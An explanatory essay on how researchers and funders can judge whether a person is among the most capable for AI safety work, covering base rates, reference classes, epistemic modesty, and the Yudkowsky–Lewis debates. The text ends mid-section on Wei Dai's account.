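# Judging whether you are among the most capable people on a problem: self-assessment and comparative advantage in AI safety research

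## What it means to be among the most capable people on a problem

AI safety research is the search for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including a global catastrophe. Relatively few people do it full time, and many more are considering it. A researcher thinking of giving up other work to enter the field has to judge in advance how much they could contribute. So does a funder deciding whether to support that researcher or somebody else. Both tend to ask whether the researcher is one of the best people for the problem.

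Experience often doesn't settle whether someone is among the most capable people on a problem. Pranjal Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), reports months of applying for AI safety positions, mostly without success so far. He collected the projects on offer at four fellowships, which train new researchers under experienced ones, and came to regard each project as a bet on a line of work. A rejection from such a programme could mean that the applicant lacks skill, that other applicants were stronger, or that nobody that season had bet on what this applicant does well.

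### Skill, rank, fit and contribution

"Am I one of the best?" covers at least four things. Absolute skill is what a person can do, without comparison to anyone else. Rank is where the person stands among a stated group on a stated kind of work. *Personal fit*, a 2021 article by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, defines personal fit as the person's long-term productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. Marginal contribution is the difference between what happens if the person does the work and what happens if they do not.

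The answers can differ widely, as in this invented case. A laboratory has one opening for a research engineer. Ana's absolute skill is enough for the job, in which she would complete 12 useful experiments a year. Of the 600 or so people already doing technical safety work, 150 would complete more, so she would rank 151st. The other people likely to take the job would average 8, which gives her a personal fit of 12/8, or 1.5. The runner-up would complete 11, so the laboratory gains one experiment a year by hiring Ana. If the job would otherwise have stayed empty, it would gain all 12.

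That last calculation still assumes the runner-up then does nothing useful. If he instead takes another safety job that would have stood empty and completes 9 experiments there, the field gets 21 experiments with Ana and 11 without her, so her marginal contribution is now 10. Funders face the same complication. In *Doing good together*, Benjamin Todd (2018) considers a donor who could fill a charity's $100,000 funding gap. Other donors would probably fill it in time, so the gift achieves less than it first seems to, but it still achieves something because those donors can now give elsewhere.

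80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) traces the difficulty to comparing what happens with a person's action to what happens without it. This method worked well enough when few people were involved, but it starts to break down in a community of thousands who respond to what each member does. According to the wiki entry *Altruistic coordination*, Todd calls ignoring those responses "single-player thinking". A person's single-player advantage is therefore the role in which they would do most good if nobody else changed what they do. Their comparative advantage is the role in which they add most once others' abilities and responses are taken into account, and it can be one where their personal fit is lower.

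People can also misjudge their skill and their rank separately. If Ana expects to complete 15 experiments, her error is overestimation, because she thinks her performance is better than it is. If she believes she ranks 50th, she places herself too high, which is overplacement. If she believes she ranks 300th, she places herself too low, which is underplacement. Someone can underestimate her own performance and still rank herself too high, because she underestimates everyone else's even more.

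### The reference class and the size of the field

A rank is meaningful only relative to a reference class, the group with which the person is compared. Suppose that 500,000 people could do better machine-learning research than Ben, another invented researcher. Among everyone alive, he is in the top hundredth of one percent. Among the two million people able to do such research at all, he is in the top quarter. Most of the people ahead of him are unwilling to work on safety, so among the 10,000 who are willing, only 1,000 are better, and he is in the top tenth. But employers have already selected from this group, and 300 of the 600 people who hold technical jobs in the field are better than Ben, so he would be about average there.

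The real groups have no sharp boundaries. A rough indication of how many people are able comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which reports about 1.6 million US postings for AI development jobs between January 2010 and February 2026. This figure counts postings rather than people and covers sixteen years in a single country, but the pool is clearly far larger than the safety field. The willing are easier to observe when they apply. MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 new researchers with mentors in each round, received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 round and made 126 offers, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

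80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* put the number of people working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI at around 300 in 2022, and people commonly used that figure for a year or more afterwards. The latest broad count, from 2025, is given on the wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* as about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one). Roughly 500 of those do policy, governance and other non-technical work, which leaves about 600 in technical research, about double the 2022 figure.

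The count covers organisations that present themselves as AI safety organisations. The same wiki page reports that 80,000 Hours arrives at "several thousand people" working on major AI risks when researchers at universities and major AI companies are included. In March 2026, Olson counted only the companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Her figure, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, was roughly 373 full-time staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the 2025 count has 25. Hiring cannot plausibly explain that gap, so the two counts must define safety work differently. Anyone who claims to be "in the top hundred in AI safety" is relying on such a definition, usually without stating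 it.

The relevant comparison group depends on the decision. Ana's marginal contribution depends on who would do the work if she didn't, and those people would mostly come from the group willing to do it. A funder hoping to recruit eminent scientists from other fields also has reason to consider everyone able to do the work. Because the field keeps growing, a person's rank can fall while their skill stays the same. If newcomers are as good as the people already there, the 30th best of 300 becomes roughly the 60th best of 600, still in the top tenth.

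### Estimating a contribution in advance

Nobody can observe next year's experiments, so the researcher and the funder both have to estimate. They usually start with the base rate, which is the share of the reference class that has the trait in question, before considering the individual. For an offer from MATS in summer 2026, the base rate was 126 out of 2,203, or 5.7%. The choice of class again matters, since the rate was nearly 16% for the 804 people who reached the final stage, in which mentors reviewed the applicants to their own projects.

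Information about the individual should then move the estimate, by an amount that depends on how strongly that information correlates with later performance. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. 80,000 Hours cites a 2016 review of hiring methods in which the best predictors correlated about 0.5 to 0.65 with job performance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictor accounts for, here 25% to 42%, so even the best methods leave more than half of the variation in performance unexplained.

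Regression to the mean follows from this. People picked for an extreme score on a noisy measure tend to score closer to average on the next one, since part of the first score was luck. Suppose test scores and performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. An applicant scores two standard deviations above average on the test, ahead of about 98% of people. The best guess for her performance is 0.5 × 2, or one standard deviation above average, which is ahead of about 84%. The chance that her performance is at least as far above average as her test score is only about one in eight.

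The reference class often changes too. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a student in the top quarter of a graduate class, half of which goes on to academia. If the better half goes on, the student is in the top half of that new group, and could roughly forecast a place in the top half of academia. The student's true prospects are a little worse than that, because some of the good record may have been luck. Similarly, a poor early record makes a person's prospects look somewhat worse than they are.

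A probability estimate can be checked for calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If all 2,203 MATS applicants had given themselves a 20% chance, good calibration would have required about 440 offers. If they had all said 5.7%, the actual offer rate, the group would have been perfectly calibrated, but their answers would have been the same for strong and weak applicants. Calibration is useful, but a funder choosing between two people also needs estimates that distinguish the stronger from the weaker.

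How much an error in rank matters depends on the shape of the distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few cases account for a large share of the total. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since the tallest tenth of people account for only slightly more than a tenth of all the height, but research output may well be. According to a study of expert performance quoted by 80,000 Hours, the most prolific tenth of workers in a field produce around half of all contributions, and the least productive half produce 15%. 80,000 Hours argues that in the most skewed fields, a person's expected impact is roughly the value of an outsized success multiplied by its probability, and middling outcomes hardly matter.

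The shape of the distribution also changes how replaceable a top candidate is, as 80,000 Hours has pointed out about large hiring rounds. If the output of ten applicants rises in equal steps from 1 to 10, an employer who hires the best applicant instead of the runner-up gains 1, a tenth of what the new employee produces. If output instead starts at 1 and doubles at each step, the best applicant produces 512 and the runner-up 256, so the employer gains 256, half of what the new employee produces.

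### Why feedback is weak in AI safety

All of these tools need data on who turned out to do good work, and AI safety has little. The field is small and young, and it has few agreed filters for newcomers. Most of the entry programmes listed in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning, and MATS (2026) invites people from a wide range of backgrounds and career stages. This openness helps when the field is short of people, but it also means newcomers often lack a record of graded work that could be used to estimate their rank.

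Employers have instead offered rough tests, several of which 80,000 Hours collected around 2023. Google DeepMind's safety team was probably interested in interviewing engineers who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. For theoretical work, being able to get into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science was a decent sign. These tests measure absolute skill, so passing one shows that an employer might want to talk, but not how many other people would also pass.

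MATS's scoring for empirical research shows how much judgement goes into a filter. Research skills make up half of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%, and MATS multiplies the research part by 0.6 when an applicant's experience is distant from the projects they applied for. That multiplier may be right, but another programme could defend 0.9, which would change the order of the applicants.

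Feedback on the work itself varies with the kind of work. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research (research on getting AI systems to do what people want), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three domains. In "number-go-up" domains, people ask whether a clear quantitative measure improved. In normal science, they ask whether the result is interesting, whether the hypothesis fits the data and whether the mathematics is correct. Conceptual research offers no such checks, so evaluators mostly have to think and argue about it. Carlsmith places a lot of alignment research in normal science and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it. He is more worried about the conceptual part, because philosophy and futurism rely on the same method and have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

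Some AI safety work gets quick feedback. An engineer whose code runs faster knows it the same day. Such work is legible, meaning that outsiders can check its quality without redoing it. Someone who reasons about the behaviour of future systems may wait years for a conclusive result, and has few people to ask in the meantime. Carlsmith notes that the field has few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. He is writing about training AI systems to do the research, but human beginners face the same shortage.

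Experts who do give feedback may contradict one another, because AI alignment is what its researchers often call pre-paradigmatic. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* explains that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems but have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. An exchange from May 2026 shows how deeply researchers can disagree. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wished that the typical safety researcher would choose far more ambitious problems, and praised people whose ambitious projects had not worked out. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations happen inside a neural network, had probably been bad for the field overall, because of what the people working on it could have done instead.

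Interpretability is among the largest areas of technical safety work by number of organisations. If Shlegeris is right, some of the people who rank highest in it have made a negative marginal contribution, and measuring their talent would not have revealed it. 80,000 Hours similarly warns entrants that some people in the field will probably consider their work useless, whatever it is, and that some approaches have critics who think they increase the danger. Experts also disagree about who should judge. Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, describes two expert communities in conflict over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

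### Three views and the facts that divide them

People who have thought about this problem give three kinds of advice. The first is to start from the base rate for people with a similar record and adjust only as far as good evidence justifies. The second is to judge the work instead of one's rank, and to address what is wrong or missing in it. The third, based on comparative advantage, is to take the role in which one adds the most, given what the other people available can and will do.

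Much of the disagreement is about facts. If people's ratings of their own ability are mostly noise, they should rely mostly on the base rate, unless they can judge a piece of work much better than they judge themselves. The more unequal research contributions are, and the earlier one can tell who will make the large ones, the more useful it is to know one's rank accurately. If money, position and access explain much of who succeeds, a modest record may be weak evidence about talent, and a funder can change the outcome by providing money. Someone who doubts their own judgement could defer to employers, funders and peers, if they judge ability better. If a few months of trial work can separate strong researchers from weak ones, a person doesn't need to settle the question before starting.

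## The view that one should start from the base rate

People who suspect that they are among the best for a problem usually have some sign of it, such as a mentor's praise or a quick grasp of the literature. The modest response is to start from how often people with the same sign turn out to be among the best, and to adjust that figure only for reasons an outsider would accept. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives the general principle in its strongest form. It argues that in virtually every case, a person's credence (how probable they take a claim to be) should follow mostly from the credences of their "epistemic peers and superiors". Peers are as likely as the person to be right about the question, superiors are more likely, and the person's own conviction counts for no more than that of any one peer.

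Lewis's examples are mostly public questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. But "I am one of the ten best people for this problem" is also a belief, and other people can often judge it.

### The 2010 dispute about self-importance

Users of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, had already quarrelled over a narrower version of the argument. In *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), a user called multifoliaterose criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and worked on "Friendly AI", meaning a very capable AI that would be safe for humanity. A commenter called JRMayne had written that Yudkowsky seemed to be calling himself the most important person in human history. Yudkowsky replied without disputing this, and did not respond when multifoliaterose invited him to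 disclaim it.

multifoliaterose inferred from this silence that Yudkowsky probably did believe it. He argued that the modern world is too complicated for anybody, however talented, to have good reason for such a belief before doing something that "very visibly and decisively alters the fate of humanity". The inference was weak, and he softened it after a commenter pointed him to a post in which Yudkowsky had publicly doubted his own abilities, but the general argument does not depend on what Yudkowsky believed.

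He distrusted such beliefs because "we flatter ourselves by default". He argued that humans evolved to feel good when they think well of themselves, because high status helped our ancestors reproduce, and that they fit new information into whatever story protects that feeling. In high school, for example, he believed that God planned for him to save the human race. But he also spent years underconfident, giving careless people's opinions too much weight because they sounded sure. An evolutionary story and one man's memories of both overrating and underrating himself are weak evidence that people in general flatter themselves by default. Psychologists' measurements of how far people overrate themselves are better evidence.

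His remedy was to take pride in self-doubt, so that the pride partly makes up for bad news about one's abilities. The philosopher DiPaolo (2021) gives a reason to be wary of this in *I'm, like, a very smart person*. He analyses "epistemic self-licensing", in which people do something intellectually dubious because they believe their credentials make it acceptable. A habit of self-doubt could become such a credential, and people could use it to excuse a belief they have never checked. DiPaolo presents self-licensing as a possible mechanism and does not rest his case on the psychology experiments, because many findings in that field have failed to replicate.

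The first commenter to reply at length to multifoliaterose broke the charge against Yudkowsky into nine claims. Several are about the world: humanity is in danger, Friendly AI is possible, and creating it would help. Only one, that the person's work contributes to Friendly AI, is about their ability. If the claims about the world are true and most people's work does little to reduce the danger, even a small contribution makes someone's work more important than most people's. A person can therefore conclude that their work matters greatly without thinking they are especially good at it. The commenter did think Yudkowsky was overconfident about his technical ability, though less so than the post suggested.

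In response, multifoliaterose agreed with almost everything. He wrote that someone working on Friendly AI could credibly believe that their work had higher expected value than that of 99.99% of the population, and maybe more. With nearly 7 billion people alive in 2010, almost 700,000 others could still be at the same level. He denied only that Yudkowsky could credibly rank himself first among everyone who had ever lived. JRMayne complained, correctly, that the nine claims left out the strongest ones: that this person's activity matters more than everybody else's, and that nobody else can do it. From the nine claims, someone could conclude that their work matters more than most people's, but not that they are the best person to do it.

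Yudkowsky argued against the principle that nobody can have good reason to think they occupy such a position. If it were true, he argued, no problem could be both knowably critical and neglected by everyone else, because whoever noticed it would hold the belief that the principle rules out. People could then find out which problems matter for Friendly AI by studying personal psychology, which he considered absurd. A commenter called khafra replied that Yudkowsky had treated the principle as an absolute. Khafra read it as describing a reference class, the people who believe they are among the few most important in the world and have done nothing visible to show it. Belonging to that class greatly lowers the probability of being right, but khafra left open whether the evidence about AI risk, and the scarcity of serious work on it, could outweigh that. The original author endorsed this reading,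 which is easier to defend because it claims only that the starting probability is low.

Other commenters distrusted the method. When one commenter compared the institute to a doomsday cult, another objected to "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits its argument. This, the second commenter said, lets people ignore what they know about the particular case.

In October 2010 multifoliaterose listed eight of his own mistakes in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*. He had criticised Yudkowsky personally before trying other ways to make his point, and he had since learned from conversations with Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the institute, that he had misunderstood some of its activities. Like GiveWell, a charity evaluator, he still assumed by default that a charity falls far short of what it promises. He thought this assumption applied even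 more strongly to work on existential risk, where people have no fixed point against which to check their biases. In February 2014 he added a note to the original post, saying that it had carried "unnecessary negative connotations" and that he would now frame things differently. He also wrote that the criticisms no longer applied to MIRI, but he did not take back the claim that people flatter themselves.

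### Why one's own view should count only once

Lewis argues from symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their reasons, yet Adam gives a probability of 0.8 that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice gives 0.4. An outsider who knows only this should say 0.6, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Over 10,000 such trees, averaging their estimates would give the outsider smaller errors than leaning towards one of them. Adam and Beatrice have the same information about each other, so they should say 0.6 as well. Adam can't justify staying at 0.8 by pointing to the leaves he studied, because he already used them to reach 0.8 and would be counting his evidence twice.

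The same reasoning applies to ability. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.8 that she is among the ten best in her area, and a colleague who knows her work and judges people as well as she does gives 0.4. By symmetry, she should say 0.6. If the other person is a mentor who has supervised fifty researchers, she should end up much closer to the mentor's figure. Lewis compares this to owning a sundial while being able to read an atomic clock. But the symmetry holds only if she and her colleague are equally prone to error when judging her. If people tend to overrate themselves, she should move more than halfway towards her colleague's figure. If she has relevant information that her colleague lacks, such as how much of a joint paper was her own idea, she should move less.

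More judges help if their errors are independent. The average of ten independent judgements has about a third of the error of a single one. But mentors talk to one another, so their judgements of a researcher often aren't independent. Lewis gives the example of three peers whose own credences are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.53. If the second hears the first and reports a revised 0.6, the average rises to 0.6, and the first person's opinion has counted one and a half times. He therefore advises people to tell others their credence "by my lights", before adjusting for anyone else's view, and to use the adjusted figure for their own decisions.

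A rejected applicant may reply that the selectors are poor judges. Lewis responds by asking, "How are you better?" Finding faults in the selectors doesn't make the applicant's own judgement accurate, and the applicant may well share those faults. If the applicant has private evidence, such as an unpublished idea, Lewis suggests showing it to the experts and seeing how much they change their minds. As far as he can tell, even the people with the best reputation for being right against a consensus are wrong more often than not.

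Philosophers have objected that strong modesty defeats itself, because few of them accept it, so a modest person should defer to them and stop being modest. Lewis admits he has no full answer and exempts modesty itself from the rule. A more practical worry is that a field where everyone defers will discover nothing. Lewis again uses the two credences to reply that a researcher can judge the experts wrong on her own reasoning, accept that she is probably the one in error, and pursue the idea anyway. If many people explore unlikely ideas, there is a good chance that one of them will find a better path. A researcher can therefore be modest about her rank and still do the work. Lewis grants that few people may be able to spend years on something they expect to fail, and that the best research may need overconfident people.

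One commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* traced much of the disagreement to a question of fact. Lewis seems to think arrogance and overconfidence are the bigger problem among the people he is addressing, while Yudkowsky, who attacked modesty in the 2017 dialogue *Hero Licensing*, thinks underconfidence is.

### Starting probabilities for great influence

Another family of arguments starts from the fact that only a few people can be in a position to decide what happens to very many, and needs no facts about human bias. The "leverage penalty" lowers the starting probability of any hypothesis on which a person can affect a huge number of others, in proportion to that number. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky discusses it as an answer to a puzzle he calls Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to save an unimaginably large number of lives in return.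 However improbable the promise, a large enough number seems to make paying worthwhile. With the penalty, the probability shrinks as fast as the number grows. The economist Robin Hanson supplied the rationale that if only a handful of people can be responsible for the fate of X others, a randomly chosen person's chance of being one of them is on the order of 1 in X.

Yudkowsky knew of no better proposal, but denied that this one amounts to "an inescapable commandment of modesty". Suppose that the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the 100 billion or so humans who have ever lived determine how it goes. The starting probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Believing that you are one therefore takes about 226 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. Human eyes deliver around a million bits a second, so looking round a room is enough to convince someone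 that they live on Earth. Being one of the 10,000 people who contribute most to saving that future is a further 10 million times less likely, which adds only about 23 bits.

Those last 23 bits are the ones a researcher has to worry about. Looking round a room is strong evidence of where you are, because hardly anyone elsewhere would see the same thing, but feeling talented is weak evidence of talent, because many people without talent feel talented too. Yudkowsky objects that people who must treat every thought as possible self-delusion can never conclude that they aren't deluded, whatever the evidence. This objection is fair if no evidence is allowed to count, but a modest person can answer it by accepting evidence that self-deluded people rarely produce, such as a proof that others have checked.

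William MacAskill reached a similar starting point by asking how influential the present era is, first in a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and then in a book chapter, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). In the chapter, he defines a time's influence as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, and extends the definition to particular people at particular times. He then reasons as if we were a random sample of all the people concerned. By this rule, a guest at a party of 20 who knows nothing else has a 5% chance of being the one the host most admires. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion.

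Evidence can raise that figure, but it has to be extraordinarily strong. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument supposes that only 100 million people are yet to be born. Raising the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 would still take evidence about 3 million times as strong as a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 (the usual threshold for statistical significance). MacAskill thinks there are strong arguments that this century is unusually influential, but not strong enough to make it likely that no other time is more influential.

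Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, accepts the random-sample rule for the sake of argument but gets a much higher probability. MacAskill's figure assumes that the trillion trillion people will exist. Those who call this era pivotal mostly fear that humanity may soon die out, in which case far fewer people will follow. The right starting probability averages over the possible population sizes, and small populations contribute most to that average. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, this possibility alone gives a probability of about 1 in 77,000, since a million is 1 in 7,700 of them. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

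The exchange shows how much a starting probability can depend on how one describes the other people in the class. Little of it applies directly to a career decision, because being among the million most influential people of all time is a far more extreme claim than being among the best few dozen of the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety.

### How the choice of class changes the answer

The same thing happens with everyday numbers. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 are "the best" at some kind of research, and that a sign of talent, such as an impressive first paper, appears in 90% of them and 5% of the rest. Then 9 of the best have such a paper, and so do about 50 of the other 990. Someone with such a paper therefore has about a 9 in 59 chance, or 15%, of being among the best.

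The class could instead be the 100 serious candidates, who include the same 10. If the sign is as rare as before among the other 90, it appears in an average of 4.5 of them, and the probability becomes 9 in 13.5, or about 67%, for the same person with the same paper. The paper multiplies the person's odds by 18, and the change of class multiplies them by 11.

Someone who knows that she is a serious candidate would ignore information by using the larger class. But the 67% holds only if the sign remains rare among the other candidates. If people mostly became serious candidates by writing impressive first papers, perhaps half of the other 90 have one. The probability is then 9 in 54, or about 17%, barely higher than the estimate from the larger class. If she claimed 67%, she would be counting the paper twice, first to place herself in the narrower class and then to distinguish herself from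 the others in it. This mistake is easy to make in AI safety, where fellowships select people on the same signs that those people later cite as proof of talent.

The same calculation applies to a person's own belief that they are among the best. Suppose that 90% of the 10 best people hold this belief, and so do half of the other 990. Holding it then raises the probability that a person is one of the 10 best from 1% to just under 2%.

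Defenders of modesty would choose a reference class using facts that an outsider could confirm. For example, an applicant who reached MATS's final stage can start from the 16% offer rate for finalists, but one who merely feels as good as a finalist should start from the 5.7% rate for all applicants. Lewis is especially suspicious of reasoning that leaves a person with no peers.

Sometimes two sensible classes disagree. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were on the way. Experts on explosives would have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. He suggests checking whether members of one group changed their minds after talking to the other, or what a third party with access to both decided, such as the American and German governments. He concedes that such choices leave a lot of room for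 error and bring back the personal judgement that modesty was supposed to replace. If no group stands out as better placed to know, he would have little confidence in any answer.

New fields are even harder because there are few peers to consult. Lewis faced this in his work on catastrophic biological risks, so he imagined many people at least as reasonable as himself studying the question and asked whether he would expect them to agree with him. This is a weak check for a researcher estimating her own rank, since she has to predict their views using the same judgement that is in doubt.

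## The view that one should judge the work, not one's own rank

A researcher can avoid that problem by not estimating her rank. Instead, she reads what other people have produced, works out what is wrong or missing, and tries to fix it. In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky (2017) defends this approach through an imaginary conversation about a piece of fan fiction. He set the conversation in 2010 but wrote most of it in 2014, when he already knew how well the story had done.

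### The argument over 10% and 0.1%

In the dialogue, the Yudkowsky of 2010 has started *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that he hopes will convey what thinking rationally is like. A masked stranger, who is Yudkowsky from 2014, tells him that it will become, among other successes, the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on one fan-fiction site. The stranger asks how likely success at least that great seems, and the younger Yudkowsky says about 10%. Pat Modesto, a critic who knows the fan-fiction community well, thinks 0.1% is generous.

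Pat starts from the base rate. He discards 90% of the 500,000 stories as bad and 90% of the rest as uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. He grants that Yudkowsky could reach the top tenth of those, which gives Yudkowsky a one-in-500 chance of being the best. Pat then lowers the estimate to one in 1,000 because other sites host better stories.

The younger Yudkowsky took none of these steps and instead asked himself which bets he would accept. He would bet $1 on success to win $20, which breaks even at a probability of about 5%. He would start to feel nervous about promising to pay $4 on success in return for $1 on failure, which breaks even at 20%. He picked a figure between the two, 10%, or odds of nine to one against.

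Pat asks what Yudkowsky has written before that could justify such a number. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license", meaning that Pat wants proof that Yudkowsky already has enough standing to make the attempt. Pat replies, fairly, that this attacks his motives and doesn't answer the question.

Yudkowsky's better answer is that anyone can read the competition. If Pat's calculation is right, there should already be hundreds of stories roughly as good as the one he plans to write. Yudkowsky has read the most admired ones and doesn't think there are, so he learns nothing more from the number of competing authors. This is a good reason to depart from a base rate when the quality of the work is visible. But the argument assumes that he can judge a book he has barely begun, and that the best story will get the most reviews. One commenter on the dialogue pointed out that Pat also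 ignores the evidence that Yudkowsky has started writing and feels it is going well. A physicist who has a solution in mind and is making progress on the details deserves more credence than one who only thinks she could find a solution if she tried.

### Choosing a class that predicts failure

Yudkowsky accuses people like Pat of "cherry-picking a reference class that predicts failure", which they can do to anybody. He illustrates this with a second critic, Maude Stevens. Pat thinks that making an important contribution to AI alignment should be easier than writing the most reviewed fan fiction, because almost nobody is working on alignment in 2010. Maude thinks this is absurd, because she counts machine ethicists, economists who study unemployment and everyone in machine learning as competitors. Both critics claim to speak for the outside view (judging a case by how similar cases turned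 out), but they disagree about which project is easier.

The younger Yudkowsky agrees with Maude that alignment is harder, but he reaches that view by comparing the two tasks instead of counting rivals. An idea in alignment has to take a precise mathematical form that meets many requirements at once, with little room for error, whereas many different novels could succeed. The stranger explains the critics' behaviour by saying that people resent anyone who reaches above their station and adjust their probabilities to match. Yudkowsky invented both critics, so the dialogue is no evidence that real sceptics think this way, and a resentful critic's estimate could still be accurate.

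Pat also tries breaking the project into steps. He gives an 80% chance that Yudkowsky stays enthusiastic, 50% that he writes fast enough, 25% that he can get the story in his head onto the page and 50% that he learns quickly enough. The product is 5%, before Pat considers the audience. Pat treats this figure as damning, though it is half of Yudkowsky's estimate and fifty times Pat's own. Yudkowsky objects that the steps aren't independent, since an enthusiastic author also writes faster, and that the book could succeed even if one of them failed. Anyone can make such an estimate as low as they like by adding more steps, including an estimate of their chances in an AI safety career.

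### Keeping attention on the project

Finally, Yudkowsky argues through his younger self that "the thing I should be thinking about is just the work itself." Answering Pat uses up effort that could have gone into the next chapter, and someone who has publicly defended a decision finds it harder to reverse. The stranger suggests spending a day without thoughts that predictably won't help the project succeed.

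Pat answers that such thoughts help by keeping people away from projects that will probably fail. Pat is right, because the stranger's rule counts only the cases in which the project succeeds. That omission does less harm here because the decision never depended on the 10% estimate. The younger Yudkowsky writes in his spare hours, finds it easy, hopes to learn why his other book is going so slowly, and plans to give up if the story doesn't work the first time. He could reasonably have gone ahead even if the estimate had been 0.1%. The estimate matters more for someone who has to leave a job to find out whether they can do alignment research.

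### When a field leaves good work undone

Judging the work can still mislead a newcomer who sees a gap that experts have left for good reason. Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), the book that the dialogue supplements, discusses how to recognize such gaps. A $20 bill on a quiet street may well be real, but one that has lain for hours on the floor of a busy station is probably fake, because somebody would have taken a real one. An apparent error in short-term share prices is suspect for the same reason, since thousands of skilled people compete to find errors and make money by correcting them. A mistake can last if nobody gains by fixing it.

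Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such lasting failures into three groups. The people who decide may gain nothing from doing better. They may be unable to get reliable information that others have. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that is bad for all but that nobody can escape by acting alone. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarises the practical lesson as being that going against the experts usually fails when the aim is to win something scarce and widely wanted, such as money or fame. It can make sense, on his summary, when bad incentives stop a field's institutions from acting on what many of their own experts know.

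Many people want a place on an AI safety fellowship, so an applicant should expect strong competition. But a research problem that funders don't reward could stay open for years without being especially hard. In *Hero Licensing*, the stranger asks which grantmaker would be paid less if alignment were important and neglected. None would, so the neglect wasn't evidence that grantmakers had studied the problem and rejected it.

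However, noticing that a problem is neglected doesn't show that one can solve it. The stranger concedes that a field can neglect an important problem while its incentives prevent any individual from doing much about it. *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter of the book, describes people who rushed into such situations without checking and failed, usually because they thought it was enough to do better on the one thing they cared about. In a passage that a commenter on Aaronson's review quotes, Yudkowsky says that finding the right expert in an existing dispute takes far less work than making an original contribution to a reasonably healthy field. Many people who correctly saw in 2010 that alignment was neglected may have been unable to advance it.

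The book's main example is less decisive than it looks. Yudkowsky sided with bloggers who thought that Japan's central bank was creating too little money. The bank changed course, and he reports that output, which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3%. One commenter doubted that the old policy had been so bad, noting that output per working-age adult had grown by 1.4% a year from 1992 to 2007, compared with 2.0% in the United States. Another pointed out that the bloggers included economists with good records, so a modest person could have reached the same conclusion by trusting them.

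A smaller case fits the view better. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression, and the usual light box hadn't helped. He found no study of much brighter light, so he spent about $600 on 130 bulbs to try it. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. One patient's improvement is weak evidence that the treatment works, but trying it was easier than working out whether he was qualified to propose it.

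### Recognising people better than oneself

People can ignore their rank without thinking highly of themselves. In *The Level Above Mine* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he had not matched the physicist E. T. Jaynes's mastery of probability theory and might lack the talent to reach it. When he asked a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, whether he knew anyone clearly more naturally intelligent than Yudkowsky, Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway. Yudkowsky accepted that Conway might surpass him in every respect, and said that he wrote partly so that someone younger and more able could start from his results. He considered this effort better proof of humility than admitting that one might be wrong and then carrying on as before.

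The essay also gives a reason to distrust rankings. Yudkowsky thought that people can't distinguish between levels of ability far above their own, and guessed, without evidence, that this starts about one standard deviation above their own level. Herreshoff replied that he could best recognise great ability in mathematics because it was his own strength. He put Yudkowsky well ahead of Conway in philosophical intuition. If they are right, a judge's ranking of the most capable people partly reflects the judge's own strengths.

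Yudkowsky has sometimes taken rank into account. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, his follow-up to that essay, he recalls an eager volunteer for Friendly AI who had a master's degree in chemistry, and says he had trouble explaining to the man that he "didn't have a hope". This judgement is much like the one Pat makes in the dialogue. Yudkowsky may have been right about the volunteer, and if so, an outsider's estimate of someone's ability can be useful.

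### Wei Dai's underestimate

The best example of someone losing out by thinking about rank is Wei Dai, an independent researcher, who describes his experience in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (November 2025). As a first-year computer science student, Dai read a Vernor Vinge novel and began to worry that AI would eventually take over. He decided that he wasn't clever or conscientious enough for AI safety, and that plenty of smarter, harder-working people would eventually do it. He took no AI courses and went into applied cryptography, hoping to reduce the danger indirectly by making networks more secure.

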